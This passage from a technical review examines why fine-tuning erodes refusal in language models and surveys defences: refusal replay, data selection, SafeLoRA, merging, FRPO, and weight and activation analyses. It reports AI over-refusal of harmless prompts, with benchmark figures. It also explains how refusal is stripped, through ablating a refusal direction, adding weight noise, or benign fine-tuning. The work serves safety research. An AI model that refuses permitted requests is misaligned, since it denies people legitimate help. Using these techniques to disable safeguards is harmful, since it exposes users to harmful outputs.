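The headline result, a drop in harmful compliance on Llama from 59.23% with random selection to 13.70% with DataRx, overstates the value of the ranking. DataRx chooses only among refusals of harmful requests, whereas random selection also picks up compliant answers. Compared with balanced refusals, a fairer baseline, DataRx still roughly halves harmful compliance for Llama and Qwen with BeaverTails, but its advantage with Aegis is one to three percentage points. The choice of dataset mattered more than the selection of examples within it, since even random Aegis examples protected Llama and Mistral better than the best BeaverTails examples did.

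DataRx can also select from synthetic data. Using it to select GR-SAP examples, instead of selecting them at random, lowered harmful compliance from 11.99% to 3.40% on Llama and from 9.97% to 4.73% on Qwen, but only from 53.67% to 50.33% on Mistral. Task accuracy generally changed by no more than about two points.

Zhang and colleagues also found that more safety data wasn't always better. During maths training, a larger share of random BeaverTails examples made the models less safe, and a larger share of Aegis examples sometimes did too. Where safety improved, over-refusal on XSTest generally rose.

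### The cost in over-refusal

How much refusal replay increases over-refusal depends on the test. In the factorial study, switching from distillation to refusal replay lowered Mistral's harmful compliance by 45.7 points, but raised over-refusal by 48.3 points on OR-Bench-hard and 20.1 on XSTest. Whether the drop in harmful compliance is worth the extra refusals depends on how often real users ask questions like those in each test.

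Adding harmless prompts phrased like jailbreaks to refusal training reduces unnecessary refusals. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained on the same harmful prompts in the same order, with or without an equal number of these harmless look-alikes. The training covered only safety, with no other task. Llama-3-8B started with 11.5% harmful compliance and refused 22.4% of a test set of look-alikes. Training on refusals alone changed these figures to 2.1% and 83.8%, while including look-alikes changed them to 5.1% and 49.0%. Refusals of plainly harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 32.0% without look-alikes and to 14.3% with them.

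Their results also suggest that picking difficult examples, as DataRx does, increases over-refusal. Compared with a random selection, using the harmful prompts that the model most often answered in the mixed training reduced harmful compliance from 7.9% to 5.1%, but increased refusals of the look-alikes from 30.0% to 49.0%.

The factorial study by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado had similar results on a smaller scale. For two task orders on Mistral, they changed the 500 replay examples from 350 harmful and 150 harmless to 250 of each. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in one order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the other, while harmful compliance rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%, respectively. In a different setup, *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) also settled on equal amounts, with 1,200 examples of each.

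General data is a less dependable remedy for over-refusal. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports tests on a small Portuguese-language model that varied only the share of general data. Over-refusal was 9.2% with 10% general data, 5.4% with 30%, 21.2% with 50% and 9.2% with 60%. The tests followed a run that added many more refusals but no general data and nearly doubled over-refusal, which had seemed to show that the model needed a larger share of general data.

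Harmless examples seem to help most when they share the wording of the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) builds them from phrases that a model has come to associate with refusal. For example, "inject" and "drop" sound dangerous in some contexts but are routine in database work. Its examples limited over-refusal much better than Alpaca did, even in smaller quantities. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) taught models to refuse certain political requests. Adding closely paired harmless requests cut over-refusal near the boundary by 48 points on one model and 53 on another, while refusals of the intended requests fell by only 3 and 4 points.

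This raises a doubt about the over-refusal figures in the factorial study. Its harmful replay prompts were plain requests, while its harmless ones were phrased elaborately, like jailbreaks. A model could learn to tell them apart by style and refuse any short prompt that looks suspicious, as many in OR-Bench-hard do. Plainly worded harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones might have reduced safety less and prevented more over-refusal. Style is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gupta and colleagues used jailbreak-style prompts for both the harmful and the harmless examples and still saw substantial over-refusal.

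### Familiar prompts and missing measurements

A low harmful compliance rate after refusal replay is more convincing when the test requests differ from the replayed ones. In the factorial study, the test and replayed requests came from different datasets. The combined losses also worked on three further sets of harmful requests, except that Llama ended at 4.7% on one set, slightly above its original 4.1%. But all the test requests were direct and in English, much like the replayed prompts. The two are more alike in the OLMo 2 experiment, where the original alignment data includes WildGuard and WildJailbreak, and two of the four test sets come from the same collections. None of these tests shows whether a replayed refusal holds up in a long conversation or in another language. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained their models on German news, so harmful requests in German would have been a natural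 addition.

The factorial study also fixed the replay set at 500 examples, the LoRA rank at 16 and each active loss coefficient at 1. Distillation might preserve less with 50 examples, and a weaker refusal loss might cause less over-refusal. The models in all these experiments have at most 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar.

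The factorial, GR-SAP and DataRx experiments all measured performance on the fine-tuned tasks, but none included a separate test of general capability. They show that a model can learn a new task while refusing harmful requests, but not how much of its other knowledge it keeps, or whether replaying refusals would still be necessary alongside a regulariser that preserved that knowledge.

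## How the weights move

The behavioural experiments show that fine-tuning can damage refusal, but they reveal little about how. In the quadratic approximation used earlier, $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^\top F\Delta\theta$, a small update does a lot of damage if it lies in a direction where $F$, the Fisher information on harmful requests, is large. Researchers have tried to find those directions and build defences around them.

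### Estimating curvature block by block

For a model with 8 billion weights, $F$ has 64 quintillion entries, far too many to compute. Guo and colleagues instead treat each weight matrix in each layer as a separate block and ignore interactions between blocks. For block $b$ they calculate

$$\hat F_b=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N g_i g_i^\top,\qquad g_i=\nabla_{\theta_b}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a harmful request, $y_i$ is a refusal written by GPT-4o, and $N$ is 100. Each gradient $g_i$ is the direction in which a change to the block would most quickly raise the probability of that refusal. Averaging the products shows which directions matter for many refusals at once.

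The eigenvalues of $\hat F_b$ give the curvature in each direction. The largest, $\lambda_{b,1}$, is the block's *sharpness*. Moving the weights a distance $\alpha$ in the sharpest direction raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda_{b,1}\alpha^2$, so a step of 0.1 raises it by about 1 nat if the eigenvalue is 200 and 0.01 nats if it is 2.

Sharpness measures the worst direction but not how many bad directions there are. For that, Guo and colleagues add up the top $k$ eigenvalues in every block and divide by the sum of the top 64:

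$$R(k)=\frac{S_k}{S_{64}},\qquad S_k=\sum_b\big(\lambda_{b,1}+\cdots+\lambda_{b,k}\big).$$

If $R(1)$ is close to 1, nearly all the measured curvature lies in a single direction per block. Most updates would then miss that direction, but an update along it could do great damage. The table compares refusals with answers to SciQ, a set of science questions, in the stock Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Measure | Average | Layer 29 | Layer 30 | Layer 31 (last) |
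|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals: $R(1)$ | 0.491 | 0.626 | 0.718 | 0.431 |
| Science answers: $R(1)$ | 0.271 | 0.143 | 0.223 | 0.185 |
| Refusals: $R(5)$ | 0.657 | 0.756 | 0.846 | 0.555 |
| Science answers: $R(5)$ | 0.516 | 0.397 | 0.473 | 0.365 |

Refusal is more concentrated than science knowledge, especially near the output. The contrast is weaker when measured by the number of eigenvalues above a fixed cut-off, which is 8 for refusals and 11 for science answers.

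Some concentration is inevitable, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, however many weights the block contains. The comparison with SciQ matters more, but it may be unfair because refusals resemble one another, often down to the opening words, while science answers vary from question to question. Refusal gradients therefore probably point in similar directions. A fairer comparison would use 100 harmless questions that all call for a similar stock reply.

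Springer and colleagues found a similarly steep fall in eigenvalues in every type of weight matrix in the chat models they studied. They flattened each matrix into a vector, compressed it to 4,096 numbers by random projection, and used gradients from 100 "safe" answers in BeaverTails. Many of those answers comply with the request, so the result may reflect inoffensive answering as much as refusal. They also didn't measure an unrelated task for comparison, so their spectra can't show that safety is unusually concentrated.

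### Sharpness before and after fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues next measured how training changes curvature. Training Llama on about 10,000 extra refusals reduced its sharpness on refusals roughly 100-fold in most layers. They then fine-tuned this safer model on 100 Alpaca examples. Sharpness kept falling in the middle layers but rose near the output. It rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's *down projection*, the matrix that carries the feed-forward network's result back into the main stream of activations. For comparison, they trained a copy of Llama on SciQ and then on the same 100 Alpaca examples. Its final-layer sharpness on science answers rose only 1.2-fold after the Alpaca training.

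Guo and colleagues conclude that benign fine-tuning disrupts a narrow pathway near the output, which normally turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. Their activation-patching experiments also point to the last layer.

The curvature estimate depends on how well the model already predicts the written refusals. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, and we group all other tokens together. The gradient with respect to the correct token's logit is $1-p$, and the estimate squares this to give $(1-p)^2$. If $p$ falls from 99% to 96.7%, the estimate rises about 11-fold. The true Fisher information, which averages over the model's own answers, is $p(1-p)$ and rises only about threefold.

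So the rise in sharpness may partly reflect the model becoming less likely to refuse. The earlier fall in sharpness has the same problem, because the 100 test requests came from the data used to teach the extra refusals, and training on an answer shrinks its gradient. This also affects the comparison with science, because accuracy on SciQ dropped much less (from 90.9% to 77.4%) than refusal did.

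This objection doesn't easily explain where the change occurs. A larger error at the output would tend to increase gradients throughout the network, but sharpness fell in the middle layers. Something does seem to change towards the end.

Freezing the last few down projections may not be enough to protect refusal, because changes elsewhere can alter what reaches the final layers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained LoRA on the attention matrices alone, leaving every down projection untouched, and Llama-3-8B's harmful compliance still rose by more than 30 points.

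Low sharpness also does not guarantee robustness. If the safer Llama really had 100 times less curvature, the same small change in the weights should have done about a hundredth of the damage. But full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised its harmful compliance from zero to 59.6%, and the stock model's from 6.2% to 75.4%. Either the weights moved beyond the region where the quadratic formula holds, or the measured sharpness mostly reflected how well the model had fitted the refusals.

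### Avoiding examples that conflict with refusal

A simpler explanation for lost refusal is *gradient conflict*, in which a few training examples happen to push the weights in the same direction as harmful data would. If this is the cause, leaving those examples out should prevent the loss.

Stock Llama still lost about half of its refusals when Guo and colleagues trained it on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. They chose those examples with a method from He, Xia and Henderson (2024), which ranks examples by cosine similarity with a harmful gradient. They also ran the same test on two safer versions of the model and tried a second selection method, from Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025). The table shows harmful compliance after full fine-tuning.

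| Starting Llama model | Before (%) | 100 random examples (%) | Low conflict, first method (%) | Low conflict, second method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 6.2 | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| 256 extra refusals | 0 | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| 10,000 extra refusals | 0 | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Avoiding conflict reduced the damage in five of the six comparisons, by up to 29 points, but more than half of the harmful requests still received harmful answers. In the sixth, the selected examples did worse than random ones. That reversal may be partly noise, because elsewhere in the paper training on 100 random examples gives 59.6% for the same model, not 63.4%.

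Guo and colleagues say in their introduction that the test rules out conflict as the primary cause. Their later wording, that conflict affects the severity of the loss but isn't necessary for it, fits the numbers better. Results from Springer and colleagues also suggest that conflict matters. When they fully fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on Alpaca examples that other researchers had picked for their resemblance to harmful data, its harmfulness score reached 3.70 out of 5, compared with 1.76 after fine-tuning on random examples.

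The ranking describes gradients only at the start of training, before the 25 updates. The damage therefore fits the argument behind the fourth-power law, but it may also arise because cosine similarity with one harmful dataset is a poor measure of conflict. Repeating the ranking every few updates would help separate these explanations.

### Scoring an update by its direction

Springer and colleagues' *Overlap Score* uses the whole weight change instead of the first gradient. For each weight matrix it is

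$$\text{OS}=\big(\Pi\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)\big)^\top \hat F\,\big(\Pi\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{vec}$ flattens the matrix and $\Pi$ is the random projection to 4,096 dimensions. Apart from a factor of one half, this is the quadratic formula for refusal loss, applied to one block. A high score means that the weights moved a long way, or in a sensitive direction, or both.

Two models were trained on seven datasets. Another model then used a scale from 1 to 5 to score their answers to 520 harmful requests. The table gives harmfulness after full fine-tuning.

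| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| Maths, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples resembling harmful data | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 |

Under full fine-tuning, the two bad-advice datasets had Overlap Scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, while the three benign datasets in the first rows scored much lower. This is a success for a measure that doesn't use the model's answers. The exception was the selected Alpaca set, which was very damaging but had a score not clearly different from those of the benign data.

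For benign fine-tuning, the score looks less useful. Training on maths made Qwen3 almost as harmful as training on bad financial advice did, yet Springer and colleagues place maths in the low-scoring group. The score may be better at recognising bad advice than at ranking harmless datasets by risk. It also needs $\Delta W$, so a developer can compute it only after training the model, although Springer and colleagues present it as a way to assess risk in advance. At that point, asking the model 520 harmful questions takes little compute and is a more direct test.

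The random projection may hide small overlaps. Reducing millions of weights to 4,096 numbers adds an error of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, to the cosine between two directions. An update that avoids a sensitive direction would still appear to have a small component in it, and a larger update would have a larger false component. So the score partly measures the size of the update. Showing that the update's direction adds information beyond its size would require comparing the score with plain distance from the original weights.

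With LoRA, the relationship between score and harmfulness largely disappeared. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which makes the original Fisher matrix a poor guide. The curvature could also have changed during training, since LoRA ran for three passes instead of one. In either case, the sensitive directions in the original model are unreliable for predicting harmfulness after what may be the most common kind of fine-tuning.

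### Does refusal have weights of its own?

If a small, separate set of weights controlled refusal, a developer could freeze those weights during fine-tuning or restore them afterwards. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence for such a set. According to Springer and colleagues, it found that removing a particular 3% of the weights made safety collapse, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect.

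Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in the title of their paper, *Safety Subspaces Are Not Distinct*. Despite that title, Guo and colleagues cite it among the work showing that a few neurons, layers and directions control safety. Both claims could be true if refusal depends on very few directions that other abilities also use. For example, eight directions might govern both refusal and instruction-following, in which case freezing them would protect refusal but make the model hard to fine-tune.

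The question could be settled for a given model by comparing the sensitive directions themselves. If $P_r$ projects onto the top $d$ directions for refusal and $P_g$ onto the top $d$ for general capability, their overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert P_rP_g\rVert_F^2}{d},$$

which is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. The spectra from Guo and colleagues can't supply this number. They show how quickly the eigenvalues fall for refusals and for science answers, but not whether the same directions come top in both.

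Pruning can show that refusal needs certain weights and, if other abilities survive, that those abilities don't need them. But learning a new task may still require changing the same weights.

Llama's MMLU score fell by more than five points when it was trained on 10,000 extra refusals, which is some evidence that refusal and general capability overlap in the weights. Training changed all the weights, so the drop could be an ordinary side effect, but it would be surprising if refusal were fully separate from general capability.

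Random noise provides another test. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, added Gaussian noise to a chat model's weights. At a standard deviation of 0.004, refusal disappeared while general answer quality declined slowly. They infer that safety occupies a small part of the model. The result doesn't really establish this, because the expected loss from noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is

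$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12\Delta\theta^\top F\Delta\theta\big]=\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(F),$$

and the trace adds up curvature in every direction. Refusal would be equally fragile under noise if its curvature were spread evenly across the whole network. The experiment shows that refusal is more sensitive overall, but not where the sensitivity lies.

### Projecting updates with SafeLoRA

SafeLoRA, a method by Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), depends more directly on refusal having an identifiable place in the weights. It assumes that the difference between a chat model and its base version marks out safe directions for further change. For each weight matrix, it calculates

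$$V=W_{\text{chat}}-W_{\text{base}},\qquad P=\frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F}.$$

SafeLoRA then compares the fine-tuning update $\Delta W$ with the projected update $P\Delta W$, and uses $P\Delta W$ instead if their cosine similarity is no higher than a threshold $\tau$. This keeps movement along the directions that post-training used. Springer and colleagues' account implies almost the reverse, that movement along the directions to which refusal is sensitive is the danger. The two sets of directions may differ, since post-training also teaches style, helpfulness and much else.

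Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied SafeLoRA to the models they had trained only on tasks in their factorial replay study. With $\tau=0.5$, Llama's average harmful compliance fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, but its over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. Mistral's harmful compliance was slightly higher with the projection (72.4%) than without it (69.6%).

These figures suggest that SafeLoRA may work by partly undoing the fine-tuning. The original Llama had 5.8% harmful compliance and 72.4% over-refusal. Projection moved the fine-tuned model 55% of the way back on the first measure and 53% on the second. Ideally, a method that isolated safety would have restored refusals of harmful requests without bringing back so many refusals of harmless ones.

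The formula can have this effect because $P$ isn't a true projection. A true projection would keep part of the update at full size, but dividing by $\lVert V\rVert_F$ rescales that part. If $V$ is spread evenly over $m$ directions, $P$ multiplies the update in each of them by $\lVert V\rVert_F/m$. With a norm of 10 and 1,000 directions, only 1% of the update in those directions would remain.

The results at other thresholds fit this explanation. In one Mistral sequence, harmful compliance was 77.5% at $\tau=0.1$, 72.9% at 0.3 and 77.5% at 0.5. At $\tau=1$, when SafeLoRA replaces every update, compliance fell to 50.4%, close to the original model's 52.1%, which deleting the updates would also have given. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not measure task performance after projection, so we can't tell how much of the new skill survived. They also did not retrain later tasks on the projected models,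 which might have made SafeLoRA more effective.

### Merging the original and tuned weights

The natural control for SafeLoRA is to shrink the whole update without looking for safe directions. Merging does exactly that. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned chat models with LoRA and then took a weighted average:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=(1-\lambda)\theta_0+\lambda\theta_{\text{tuned}}=\theta_0+\lambda\Delta\theta.$$

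They tried nine values of $\lambda$, from 0.1 to 0.9, and kept the one with the best validation score on the new task, without considering safety. The table gives the rate of harmful compliance on 330 requests, averaged over three training runs. The rates for the original models were 1.2% (Llama) and 9.1% (Qwen).

| Task | Llama-3-8B: tuned / merged (%) | Llama task score: tuned / merged | Qwen2.5-7B: tuned / merged (%) | Qwen task score: tuned / merged |
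|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 12.4 / 6.4 | 67.8 / 69.2 | 17.9 / 12.3 | 65.9 / 67.0 |
| Medical answers | 38.9 / 4.1 | 57.1 / 57.4 | 12.4 / 11.1 | 57.5 / 57.2 |
| Code | 11.7 / 4.3 | 74.2 / 75.3 | 8.0 / 7.9 | 88.1 / 89.4 |
| Tool use | 3.5 / 2.4 | 89.9 / 92.7 | 8.1 / 9.4 | 93.7 / 94.9 |

On Llama, merging removed much of the damage to refusal without hurting performance on the new task, although harmful compliance always stayed above the original 1.2%. Qwen had less damage to repair, and on tool use merging made the damage slightly worse. Merging also restored most of the instruction-following ability that Llama had lost, so its benefit isn't specific to refusal.

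Merging the tuned weights with the original ones can help preserve refusal even if no weights are specific to it. Suppose refusal loss is quadratic around the original weights and task loss is quadratic around the tuned ones. As the weights move from original to tuned, refusal loss then rises fastest near the end, where task loss falls slowest. Halving the update therefore cuts the refusal loss to a quarter but keeps three quarters of the reduction in task loss.

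The choice of $\lambda$ strongly affects harmful compliance. On the medical task, Farn and colleagues also tried SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. The two paths are nearly identical for models this similar, yet SLERP left harmful compliance at 24.3%, compared with 4.1% for linear merging, almost certainly because the $\lambda$ chosen on validation data was larger. SLERP's task score was only half a point higher. A developer who tunes $\lambda$ on the task alone could therefore lose most of the safety benefit for a very small gain in task score.

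In a comparison with merging, neither dropout nor weight decay did much to protect refusal. On the reasoning task, Llama's harmful compliance was 30.7% with weight decay and 12.4% without it. Weight decay probably didn't cause this difference, because at the learning rate used, even the strongest setting would shrink the LoRA weights by at most 2.5% over 500 updates. The difference more likely reflects training length or variation between runs, which is also a reason for caution about the smaller differences in the table.

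### Slower training and weight averaging

Kim and colleagues argue that much of the reported damage comes from poor training settings. They fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and Alpaca, varying the learning rate, the batch size and the number of examples per update, and trained for longer when learning was slower. In the table, an answer to a harmful request counts as harmful if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. MT-Bench scores general answer quality from 1 to 10.

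| Method | Dolly: harmful compliance (%) / MT-Bench | Alpaca: harmful compliance (%) / MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.0 / 4.46 | 18.5 / 4.98 |
| Best training settings | 4.6 / 4.89 | 8.1 / 4.67 |
| Penalty on distance from original weights | 14.4 / 3.81 | 18.5 / 4.13 |
| Replay of safety examples | 4.8 / 4.30 | 9.8 / 4.97 |
| Weight averaging | 2.7 / 4.33 | 3.1 / 5.38 |

Careful settings protected refusal about as well as replaying safety examples did. The dataset also mattered. Training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, resulted in 0% harmful compliance without any special measures.

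The distance penalty works like EWC but penalises movement equally in every weight. On Alpaca it made answers worse and left harmful compliance unchanged, which suggests that staying close to the original weights is not enough if the constraint ignores direction. Kim and colleagues also report that harmful compliance rises with the distance the weights move. Given both results, distance seems to be a rough indicator of harmful compliance at best.

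Their own method keeps an *exponential moving average* of the weights during training:

$$\bar\theta_t=\eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\eta)\,\theta_t.$$

The average starts at the original model, and Kim and colleagues say it retains that model's safety. They report the best balance at $\eta=0.25$. With $\eta=0.4$, harmful compliance fell to zero, but the MT-Bench score also fell, to 3.29.

The rule, as printed, seems unable to do this. After $t$ updates, the original weights make up only $\eta^t$ of the average, which for $\eta=0.25$ is less than one millionth after ten updates. The averaged model then lags the current one by about a third of an update, so the two are practically the same. If training instead continues from the averaged weights, the rule mainly shortens each step by a quarter. Yet even $\eta=0.01$, which should change almost nothing, cut harmful compliance on Dolly from 16.0%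 to 10.2%. Some other difference between the runs must explain at least part of the benefit, such as different training settings or code that keeps the weights closer to the originals than the printed rule does.

The MT-Bench scores don't resolve this, because the original chat model could already answer such questions, so a model that learned little from Alpaca might still score well. Merging provides better evidence that moving back towards the original weights can protect refusal, because Farn and colleagues measured what the models had learned. Kim and colleagues also tried merging, and giving the original weights a half share brought harmful compliance below 3%.

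Weight averaging was also less effective against jailbreak prompts. On Qwen2.5-3B, it lowered harmful compliance from 63.5% to 3.1% on direct requests, but only from 83.1% to 70.6% on WildJailbreak. The best training settings did slightly better on WildJailbreak, at 66.7%.

### Making refusal robust before fine-tuning

A developer who releases a model can't control how other people fine-tune it. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, therefore change the original safety training. Their method, FRPO, looks for a model whose reward stays high even after later training changes its outputs. It maximises

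$$\min_{Q:\;\mathbb{E}_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim Q}\,[r(x,y)],$$

minus a penalty for departing from the model that existed before this stage. Here $r$ is the reward for an answer, and $Q$ is any model whose average divergence from the trained one is at most $\rho$. Trying every possible $Q$ would be hopeless, but the minimisation has an exact solution. With its strength fixed by a constant $\lambda$, the reward term becomes

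$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]\Big].$$

This expression gives extra weight to bad answers. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.9, while another earns 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. Both average 0.9, but with $\lambda=0.2$ the first scores 0.9 and the second only 0.45. As $\lambda$ grows, the two scores converge and FRPO becomes GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

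The algorithm samples a group of answers to each prompt, scores them, and estimates the inner average from the group. Small groups bias this estimate, so the algorithm corrects it by repeating the estimate with each answer left out in turn. It then updates the model. This needs no more sampling than GRPO does.

Sabbaghi and colleagues trained several models for safety with GRPO, including Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on grade-school maths with a wide range of settings to find out how far fine-tuning usually moves a model. Safety reward fell as the outputs diverged from the starting model, and larger models generally kept more of it. With most settings, divergence stayed within 0.3 nats per token, the point at which helpfulness had nearly collapsed too.

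Sabbaghi and colleagues report that FRPO substantially reduced the loss of safety during later supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning, while the models still learned their new tasks. FRPO also protected maths ability. After training on maths and then on code, the FRPO model was 22% more accurate on a maths benchmark than the GRPO model.

Something other than the worst-case guarantee must be protecting these models. A shift of $\ln 100\approx4.6$ nats can turn a model that complies with a harmful request 1% of the time into one that always complies. A limit of 0.3 nats per token allows a shift of 30 nats over a 100-token answer, which is enough for full compliance unless the original chance of compliance was below about one in ten trillion. FRPO presumably helps because ordinary fine-tuning is far from the worst case.

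FRPO's success suggests that the fragility of refusal depends partly on how the developer taught it. That seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' safer Llama, which had much lower measured curvature and still lost its refusals after 100 examples. But FRPO is designed to keep reward stable when the model's outputs change, which does not necessarily mean low curvature in the weights. Measuring the block-by-block Fisher information of matched FRPO and GRPO models, on refusals neither saw in training, would show whether stable reward and low curvature occur together.

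## How the internal representations move

Changing a model's weights can affect refusal only by changing what the model computes when it processes a request. For each token, every layer passes a list of a few thousand numbers, called *activations*, to the next layer. Researchers can record activations to see what fine-tuning changed, and alter them to see which changes affect refusal.

### Finding a refusal direction

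Most of this work builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared models' activations on harmful and harmless requests. If $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$ are the average activations for the two groups, the *refusal direction* is

$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Fine-tuning can change both the length of $r$ and the way it points. Cosine similarity compares the way it points before and after:

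$$\cos(r_0,r_1)=\frac{r_0\cdot r_1}{\lVert r_0\rVert\,\lVert r_1\rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 if the direction hasn't rotated and 0 if the new direction is perpendicular to the old one. Two random directions, each a list of 4,096 numbers, usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so 0.7 still indicates a close relationship.

Harmful and harmless requests differ in many ways besides how the model answers them, so $r$ might reflect topic or wording and play no part in refusal. To test this, researchers use *ablation*, suppressing the activations' component along $r$ while the model runs, and count how many refusals disappear. Arditi and colleagues found that ablation removed nearly all refusals of harmful requests in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

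Later studies suggest that refusal involves more than one direction. As Ruellan and Benavides-Prado summarise them, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) describe a cone containing many refusal directions, Pan and colleagues (2025) identify several perpendicular safety directions, and Joad and colleagues (2026) find that refusal is distributed too widely for a single direction to capture. If these studies are right, fine-tuning could leave one direction unchanged while damaging the others.

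### Does movement predict lost refusals?

Elcock and colleagues extracted directions for refusal and six other concepts, including sycophancy and power-seeking, from the models they had fine-tuned on maths or programming. They then compared the distance between the two group averages before and after training:

$$\text{separation ratio}=\frac{\lVert r_{\text{after}}\rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{before}}\rVert}.$$

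Supervised fine-tuning pushed this ratio below 1 for several concepts, including refusal, so the two groups had moved closer together. Reinforcement learning mostly preserved the distance. Supervised training with a KL penalty fell in between. In one series of maths runs, the refusal ratio was 0.87 with the weakest penalty and 0.92 with stronger ones.

Changes in distance correlated with changes in behaviour for all seven concepts. For refusal the correlation was 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.92. The paper's headline figure of 0.95 is for power-seeking. The width of the intervals implies that each correlation is based on about 20 checkpoints. These came from only four models, so they aren't independent, and the true uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals suggest.

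The correlation for power-seeking is also negative. Elcock and colleagues suggest that the extracted direction may represent the absence of the behaviour, but this can't explain the negative correlation, because swapping the two groups reverses the direction without changing the distance between them. Anyone using this distance as a warning sign would need to know beforehand whether it grows or shrinks for each concept when there is a problem. Elcock and colleagues also report that representations kept moving away from the original model during training even when a behaviour partly recovered.

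Ruellan and Benavides-Prado reach a much less encouraging conclusion from their factorial study of refusal replay and logit distillation. The table shows each model's state after three tasks, averaged over three task orders. The last column is the share of refusals that disappeared when the researchers ablated the model's own current direction.

| Model and training | Cosine with original direction | Length relative to original | Harmful compliance (%) | Refusals removed by ablation (%) |
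|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 52.1 | 42 |
| Mistral, tasks only | 0.737 | 0.72 | 69.6 | −29 |
| Mistral, refusal replay | 0.718 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 19 |
| Mistral, logit distillation | 0.976 | 1.01 | 46.7 | 32 |
| Mistral, both | 0.960 | 0.99 | 7.1 | 30 |
| Llama, before fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 5.8 | 69 |
| Llama, tasks only | 0.891 | 0.88 | 38.3 | 65 |
| Llama, refusal replay | 0.827 | 0.91 | 1.2 | 6 |
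| Llama, logit distillation | 0.995 | 1.01 | 4.9 | 71 |
| Llama, both | 0.992 | 1.00 | 1.4 | 54 |

In Mistral, task training and refusal replay rotated the refusal direction by almost the same angle, but the model answered 69.6% of harmful requests after task training and 1.0% after refusal replay. Two versions whose directions barely rotated differed by about 40 percentage points in the share of harmful requests they answered. The cosine between the original and fine-tuned directions therefore can't rank these models by safety.

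The choice of measure does not seem to explain the clash between the two studies. Elcock and colleagues used distance and the factorial study emphasised angle, but the table also includes length, which tracks safety no better than angle does. For example, refusal replay shortened Mistral's direction by 16% while making the model far safer.

The difference in training methods explains more. Elcock and colleagues never trained on refusals, so changes in refusal were usually a side effect of learning something else. Under those conditions, a model that has moved further from its starting point is usually more damaged. Refusal replay also moves the model, but towards more refusal.

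The factorial data agree with Elcock and colleagues if we leave out the versions trained on refusals. On a separate set of 60 harmful requests, Mistral refused 72% before fine-tuning, 70% after distillation and 15% after task training, and the cosines fall in the same order. However, three versions are weak evidence, and adding the two with refusal replay, which refused 99% and 94%, reduces the correlation between cosine and refusal to about 0.3. A better test would be to add checkpoints trained on refusals to the comparison by Elcock and colleagues and see whether the correlation of 0.81 holds.

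Even without refusal replay, the same amount of movement can accompany different changes in harmful compliance in different models, so a developer couldn't set one safe limit on movement for all of them. Task training shortened Mistral's direction by 28% and raised its harmful compliance by 17.5 points. It shortened Llama's by only 12% but raised compliance by 32.5 points.

### Old refusals and new ones

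Ablation better indicates whether the original refusals survived. On Llama, removing the direction eliminated 71% of refusals after distillation, close to the 69% for the original model, but only 6% after refusal replay. On the 60 test requests, refusals fell from about 59 to 17 in the distilled model and from 60 to about 56 in the replay model.

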